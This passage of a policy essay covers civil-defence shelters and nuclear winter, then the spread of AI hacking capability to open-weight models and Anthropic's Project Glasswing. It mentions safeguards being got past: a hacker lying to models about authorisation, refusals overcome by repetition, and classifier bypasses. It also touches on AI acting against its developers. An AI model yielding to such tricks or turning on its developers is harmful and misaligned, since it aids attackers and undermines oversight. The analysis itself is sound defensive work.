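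More lead time helps very little against such an attacker, who can add bombs as quickly as the defender builds shelters and at a fraction of the cost. This case falls far short of the condition that defenders gain more from a delay than attackers do.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, applied the same reasoning to missile defence in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. Under his three tests (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), a defence had to be feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that each addition had to cost less than the weapons needed to overcome it. The obvious defence to judge by these tests was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space.

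Soviet negotiators argued that if the programme went ahead, the Soviet Union would have to increase its missile force instead of reducing it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1–2% as much as the defence. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* rejects this figure and argues that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics supposed. The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never settled in practice.

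Attackers can't always overcome a defence cheaply. In the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that helped its small missile force get past the interceptors around Moscow, which a treaty limited to 100. The Soviet Union could have overwhelmed a similar American defence much more easily because it had far more warheads.

Fallout shelters also do better on Nitze's test than blast shelters. An official American slogan was "fallout protection is as cheap as dirt". Another 46 centimetres of earth cuts the dose to a tenth, so an attacker would need about ten times as much fallout to deliver the same dose. This advantage disappears if the attacker aims bombs at the people in the shelters, but an attacker who wants to destroy missile silos or refineries has little reason to target them.

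The CIA expected a full-scale American attack to cause more Soviet casualties in 1992 than in 1984, because improvements in American forces would more than offset the protection added by new Soviet shelters. The United States had many reasons for those improvements, so the forecast does not show that the shelters provoked them.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and bring freezing temperatures to the middle of continents for months, even in summer. People who survived the explosions and fallout by sheltering for two weeks could still starve afterwards, and so could people in countries that had not been attacked.

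Supporters of civil defence first questioned the science of nuclear winter. The physicist Edward Teller pointed out that nobody knew how much smoke the fires would produce or how long rain would take to remove it. By 1986 better climate models were predicting milder cooling, which some researchers compared to autumn rather than winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, but other researchers think that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than this estimate assumes.

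Their other reply was to store more food. An adult can live on about 220 kilograms of grain a year. The world normally has around 900 million tonnes of cereals in stock, enough to feed everyone for about six months if none went to animals. That would not cover a lost harvest, and the countries with the largest stocks might not share them. Smaller reserves would still help after a smaller war or a shorter disruption, so the risk of nuclear winter is a stronger reason to store food than to reject shelters.

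The CIA saw no change in Soviet civil defence after Soviet scientists began to discuss nuclear winter. But it declined to estimate how well the Soviet Union would recover from a nuclear war, partly because the effects on the climate were so uncertain.

### The revival of shelters since 2024

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led European governments to review their shelters. Those that had kept their Cold War shelters started with a large advantage.

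| Country | Shelter places | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | About 9 million, enough for everyone | Replacing old ventilation systems; higher fees from 2026 for owners who build without a shelter |
| Finland | About 4.8 million for 5.6 million people | Continues to require shelters in large new buildings |
| Sweden | About 7 million for 10.6 million people | Renovating shelters; sent every household advice on crisis and war in late 2024 |
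| Germany | About 480,000 on paper for over 83 million people | Looking for usable space in existing buildings |

Germany stopped maintaining its public shelters after the Cold War. In July 2026 it still had none ready for use, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Bis 2029 zivilschutzfähig?* (2026).

Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, considers new bunkers outdated, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Keine neuen Bunker* (2026). *Dobrindt plant digitale Infos zu Schutzräumen* describes a plan to instead give people digital information about where to shelter. In September 2026 he also announced a €10 billion pact to strengthen civil protection in towns and districts, according to n-tv's *Zehn Milliarden Euro sollen Bevölkerungsschutz in Kommunen stärken* (2026).

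These governments are mainly preparing for missiles and drones like those Russia has used against Ukrainian cities, and for an accident at a nuclear power station. Shelters are much better value against conventional weapons than against nuclear ones. A missile carrying half a tonne of explosive can wreck an apartment block, but people in a basement two streets away are fairly safe from fragments and flying glass. An attacker would have to hit each shelter directly to overcome that protection, and people can use the same basement every night.

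Conventional attacks often come with only minutes of warning, so shelters have to be nearby and open. This favours Germany's plan to use cellars, underground car parks and stations, provided someone has checked them and people know where they are. Finland uses many of its shelters as car parks and sports halls in peacetime, and their owners have 72 hours to clear them. Even there, full protection depends on the government recognising the danger about three days before the first attack.

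## How soon attackers obtain what the leading AI models can do

Defenders against AI-assisted hacking have recently had months to prepare, because a leading AI company usually develops a new capability well before attackers can obtain it. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders. The defenders' lead time depended on how soon everyone else could obtain a similar model.

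### How a capability spreads

Any given level of AI performance gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered to match it for a tenth of the cost, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models, each using more computing than GPT-3 did.

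Attackers seldom have to pay for training, because they can download an open-weight model. Thieves or careless insiders can also leak a closed one. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. A rival developer can also use distillation, training its own model on a closed model's answers. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

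Some attackers use the closed model itself, either by buying access from a customer or by lying about their purpose. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the companies had authorised the work. The models flagged ten violations of their rules in more than 1,000 sessions. The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders lead time only if the closed model's developer restricts who can use it or has safeguards that work.

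### Cheaper access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

Suppose a model with a certain hacking capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A company with $10 million can afford that capability after about two years, and a group with $100,000 after about six. But when the company with $10 million catches up, a developer still spending $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

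The largest spenders therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, so governments can get early warning by watching a few companies. Defenders who work with those companies will also have a better model than most attackers. This helps them find flaws, but it helps much less with the slower work that follows, such as installing fixes. Suppose the attackers' model could find 100 flaws, the defenders' model finds 90 of them first, and owners install half of the fixes in time. The average machine would still have 55 of the flaws. If the defenders' model had found all 100, the average machine would still have 50.

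### The gap on hacking tasks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models were behind the leading models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. Eighteen of the tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed at least ten years of security experience.

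The institute also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
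| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). For AI capabilities in general, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

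The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run company. AISI also regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few such networks.

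The gap between open and closed models is hard to date. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which passed a certain test score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. It is unclear whether 4.3 months was the gap when the closed model came out or when the open one did. Defenders want to know how long today's best model will stay out of attackers' reach, but they can measure that only after somebody has matched it. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

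### How fast hacking capabilities are growing

One way to measure progress is by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months from 2024. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind, or one doubling at the recent rate.

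*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that the British government's estimate of the time capabilities take to double has fallen from eight months to four. With faster growth, each month of AISI's gap represents a larger difference in capability. If capabilities double every eight months, a model that is 6 to 10 months ahead can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If they double every four months, a model only 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long. Defenders with the best models may thus have a larger advantage than in 2025 but less time to use it. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different sets of tasks.

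Attackers can make up some of the difference by spending more on each task. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker with a larger budget could offset much of a lag of a few months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of building exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber capabilities since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If open-weight models had followed the earlier trend six months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview in about May 2027.

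Mythos Preview was less clearly ahead of other models at finding flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Attackers may therefore have been able to find many flaws before April, but still needed people to turn those flaws into exploits.

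### Whether an open-weight model has caught up

In the spring of 2026, IAPS expected America's adversaries to match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
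|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first test | April | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models tested by July | – | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

A one-in-ten success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert somebody. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It did not take full control in any of 41 tests on part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

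Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In the meantime, it worked with selected security companies (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Researchers at Anthropic tested the model and concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. Lee used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

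Other tests put GLM-5.3 a little lower. It was about level with Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but scored 54.4% at exploiting them, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

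Epoch AI's Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Those closed models date from around the time of Mythos Preview if we count back from the October newsletter that announced the result, but from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, if we count back from GLM-5.3's own announcement.

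GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly matched Mythos Preview by the autumn, and had probably matched it on some tasks. Anthropic has an interest in describing open models as dangerous because it sells closed ones. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who defends open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

The lead time was therefore about 143 days, from 7 April to the end of August, including 14 days from Z.ai's delay. That was long enough for organisations that can patch within weeks, but only about 40% of the factories that stop once a year for maintenance would have stopped in that time. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month.

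### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals permanently. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. They argue that some people will certainly attempt mass harm, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. This argument is most persuasive for attacks that nobody knows how to defend against, because a temporary delay only postpones the damage.

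Toner replies that permanent control would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. In the earlier example, a government could at first watch everyone able to spend $100 million on training, but six years later it would have to watch everyone with about $140,000. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. Chip export controls can limit who builds the most advanced models, which need hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running an older model on eight chips.

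Toner instead wants to make the most of the adaptation buffer and, where possible, lengthen it. Developers can delay attackers' access by keeping new models private for a while, and better tests and forecasts can give defenders earlier warning. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. One year would have been more than twice the lead time defenders got with Mythos Preview.

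Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan what to do with the time. They divide the path to harm into stages and look for a way to intervene at each one. Take criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or punishing offenders.
- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, through staff training and limits on who can open sensitive files.
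- Remedy reduces the damage afterwards. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which to trust.

Modest improvements at every stage add up. If a company cuts the number of attempted attacks, their success rate and the damage from each successful attack by 30% each, the expected damage falls by about two-thirds. None of this requires controlling who has the model, and people remain free to use it for good purposes.

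Supporters of open release argue that broad access itself protects people. Open-weight models let a hospital or a volunteer programmer look for flaws without sending private data to an AI company or waiting for an invitation. IAPS points out that many volunteers who maintain important software had no access to Mythos Preview, which also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. Open access helps defenders who can act on what they find, but it does little for the owner of a machine that nobody can patch. The developer also can't withdraw the model if attackers benefit more than defenders.

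Lambert went further and wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. On 30 October, after a run of serious flaws and attacks, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The limited damage up to then is also weak evidence of what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 came out.

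Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, and the buffer for each might be too short. A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Toner's argument also does not cover AI systems that act against their own developers. Society has long adapted to criminals using new tools, but it has never dealt with machines more capable than people. Such a system would probably appear first inside a leading company, so the months open-weight models take to catch up would give no protection against it.

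## Giving defenders the strongest AI models first

Defenders had about 143 days in 2026 before attackers could download a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried to use that time through a staged-access programme called Project Glasswing.

### Who received the model

Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

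Anthropic chose these partners because many other people depend on their software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital gets the fix without using the AI model.

Access then widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a model of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, with help for hacking blocked |
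| 21 August | Business customers, through a tool that scans their code and suggests patches |
| End of August | Anyone, through GLM-5.3's weights |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass a check, including individuals |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It fitted the model with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. The classifiers pass such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps each user request on record for 30 days so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking.

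Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the classifiers. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that also blocks more harmless requests. Partners therefore lost at least two weeks' use of Mythos 5, out of about 20 weeks of lead time.

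OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. According to OpenAI, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer security requests. The Decoder describes three levels of access: the public model, a middle level for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised test attacks. At first, only approved defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

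Anthropic adopted a similar system in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also has three levels. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as checking whether a reported flaw is real, and should get an answer in about two days. Only organisations can apply for the higher levels, where users can build exploits or test systems such as power grids.

A larger programme is more likely to admit an attacker. If one approved applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, a programme with 200 members has an 18% chance of including at least one, while a programme with 100,000 members would include about 100. But attackers gain little by joining once they can download a comparable model, so developers should widen access as open-weight models catch up.

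### How a finding becomes a fix

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. A typical finding goes through these steps:

1. Claude scans a project's code and produces a candidate, which is a suspected flaw.
2. One of six outside security companies, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the fault and judges how serious it is.
3. The reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, the programmers who look after the project.
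4. The maintainers decide whether they agree, then write and release a patch. For a serious flaw this takes two weeks on average.
5. The maintainers may publish an advisory describing the flaw. It often has a CVE number, which identifies it in the main public catalogue of software flaws.

Some maintainers ask for the findings immediately, without the outside check. Whichever route a finding takes, users still have to install the patch.

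Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds. It first publishes a short fingerprint of a flaw's details, then publishes the details after the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. Anyone can then check that the details match the fingerprint. Until the details are published, outsiders can't judge the quality of the finding.

### The first results

On 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software and other important programs. According to the report, Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

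Open-source projects were much slower to fix what Anthropic found. Claude had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those 6,202, confirming 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent and that it might have missed some patches, but acknowledged that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

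The figures for flaws of every severity show how this changed over the next five months. The May figures come from a post on Openwall (2026) and Anthropic's progress report, and the November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals.

| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
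| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers were patching a larger share of the reports, but the number waiting had tripled. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, because more than 3,000 of the November total went to maintainers without an outside check.

### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the November figures "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 0.6% of the total. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September.

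That percentage makes the programme look worse than it was. Maintainers had never been told about most of the 37,966 candidates, so they couldn't have fixed them. The ledger also has far fewer fixes than Anthropic's dashboard, which had 629, and Garrity is right to complain that Anthropic's own records disagree. He had noticed a similar gap two months earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), when the dashboard had 421 fixes and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws between then and November, not 15.

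Garrity searched public records and advisories and traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Neither count includes most of the work inside the partner companies, where a programmer can fix a flaw before release without telling anyone. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though a better measure of how well Anthropic's open-source reporting works.

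About 1,650 ledger entries are marked as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic's totals were too high. Garrity also takes them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but they don't show this. The 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's worry.

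The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94% of the findings its outside reviewers examined were real. This figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

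Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and the other nine were awaiting a decision. He had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the 25 reports he had decided on. The rate may differ for other projects, because earlier AI checks had already removed many of curl's easier flaws.

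VulnCheck has seen attackers use only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But it could also be a sign of success, because attackers will use few flaws if defenders find and fix them first. Attackers never use most published flaws anyway.

Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it may benefit from doubts about a rival source of that information. Anthropic sells the models and a product that uses them to scan code, so it benefits when people believe the models find important flaws.

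In June, Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that almost nothing had been patched. His main objection was that Anthropic asked people to trust figures they could not check. The ledger partly addresses this objection, because outsiders can examine each flaw once Anthropic publishes it, but in November most entries were still only fingerprints.

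Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that nobody could be sure of this without the unpublished data. Outside tests partly support Schneier, since they showed that Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in carrying out attacks than in finding flaws.

Calling Glasswing a failure goes too far, given the repairs to Firefox and the hundreds of open-source patches. But Garrity and Schneier are right that finding flaws was the easy part, and that finding many of them is not an achievement until somebody fixes them.

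### Why repairs are slow

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who work on security in their spare time. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed longer to write patches.

Suppose a project's volunteers can spend ten hours a week on security. They receive 30 reports, of which 12 describe real flaws. Checking a report takes two hours, and fixing a real flaw takes another eight.

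| Help from outside | Volunteers' work | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 hours | 16 weeks |
| Someone else checks the reports | 96 hours | 10 weeks |
| Someone else also drafts patches, cutting each fix to three hours | 36 hours | 4 weeks |

Without help, the volunteers would miss a 90-day deadline by almost three weeks, and the finder could publish flaws they had not yet fixed. If someone else checked the reports, the volunteers would finish in time. Even with that help, they would fall behind if another 30 reports arrived in the second month.

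Anthropic also had trouble checking findings. By November, its outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, including duplicates, but only 1,862 of the findings Anthropic had sent to maintainers had gone through this review. The remaining confirmed findings could not help anyone until someone reported them.

Security work overwhelmed some projects. The developers of curl took a summer break from security reports and called it the "Summer of Bliss". The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, followed their example and paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, recalls that the team watched for emergencies but none came. Even with the pause, the foundation published a record 34 CVE numbers in September. By late October it had published 146 that year, up from three in all of 2025.

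A pause delays repairs by a few weeks, but exhausted volunteers may quit, and replacing someone who knows the code well can take much longer. A short, announced break is therefore reasonable if somebody still handles emergencies. Its main risk is that attackers also know the maintainers are away.

Anthropic has tried several ways to reduce the work. At the launch it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which would be less than $6,000 each if shared equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November. In August it promised another $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Credits can pay for an AI model to draft a patch, but not for a volunteer's time to review it.

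AI-written patches have worked well inside companies. In about three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's scanning product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. A company can tell its employees to prioritize these repairs and doesn't need to negotiate with another project first. The patches still need human review, because a hurried repair can break other software.

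In October, Anthropic introduced an opt-in scanner for open-source maintainers, who can request a scan when they have time to check the results themselves. This avoids the wait for outside reviewers but moves the work of rejecting false alarms to the maintainers, so it will help well-staffed projects more than those run by one volunteer.

### Who was left out

The first group of partners was mainly large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, water companies and ports needed help at least as much, because they have old equipment and few security staff. Until now, many of them have been safe mostly because skilled attackers had better targets. A criminal would have no financial reason to break into a small hospital if the attack would earn £2,000 on average but take £5,000 worth of skilled work. If AI reduced the cost to £200, the attack would become profitable.

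The June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. These partners joined 56 days after the launch, at most 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic expected rival companies to need another 6 to 12 months.

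Individual maintainers waited longest for a regular way to apply. The verification programme opened to them on 6 October, more than five weeks after attackers could first download GLM-5.3. Before then, maintainers could apply for access to Claude, and Anthropic scanned many of their projects. But a volunteer without Mythos access had to wait for someone else to report a flaw.

Leaving a hospital out of early access matters less if its suppliers are included. Few hospitals write much software, and most could not use a list of flaws in a scanner that only the manufacturer can repair. Giving the manufacturer early access would help them more. But a supplier can't find all of a hospital's weaknesses, such as a badly configured network or a shared password.

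Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with companies that already protect many customers, and with services such as water and electricity that people can't do without for long. They also want governments to pay engineers to work inside organisations that can't install the tools themselves. In August, Anthropic did something similar to the first suggestion when it began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 in their products. A hospital using such a product receives a suggested patch or a security alert but can't ask the model to build an exploit. This makes wide distribution much safer, though the hospital still has to act on the alert.

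### Whether the time was enough

The 143 days were most useful to organisations that write their own software and can update it quickly. Mozilla could find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the new version to users automatically. Open-source projects had less time. A 90-day deadline would fall before GLM-5.3's release only if the project received the report by 30 May. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May and 5,087 by November, so roughly two-thirds of the reports probably came after that date. By early September, maintainers had patched 421 flaws, but many users had not yet installed the patches.

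Early access helps even less with weaknesses that take years to repair, such as those that unreleased AI models have found in today's encryption.

In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that criminals could increasingly turn to capable open-weight models or buy AI hacking services on underground markets. On 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The same article quotes David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an AI system's mistakes can damage the defender's own network, while an attacker has little to lose if a victim's computer crashes.

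In the autumn, authorities in several countries reported more attacks:

- On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.
- Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).
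- On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The increase in attacks that began soon after GLM-5.3's release does not show that Glasswing failed or that the lead time ran out before defenders were ready. The British centre found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, with tools that did only what a typical attacker could already do. Glasswing mainly looks for unknown flaws, and fixing those does not protect an organisation that has not installed an old patch or has lost a password.

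It doesn't show that Glasswing succeeded either. Attackers might be using old weaknesses because defenders had removed many of the new ones, but attackers also relied heavily on old weaknesses before AI. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the programme. If attacks rose from 200 a month to 900 but would otherwise have reached 1,200, early access prevented 300 a month, but the published figures would show only the rise to 900.

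Researchers could get a better answer by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of important programs that were in use in April. If it found 100 serious flaws and defenders had patched 70 of them by the end of August, those 70 would be a reasonable measure of what defenders had achieved. To find out how much of this was due to early access, the researchers could compare programs that partners had scanned with similar programs that partners had not scanned. They would also need to know how many users had installed the patches.

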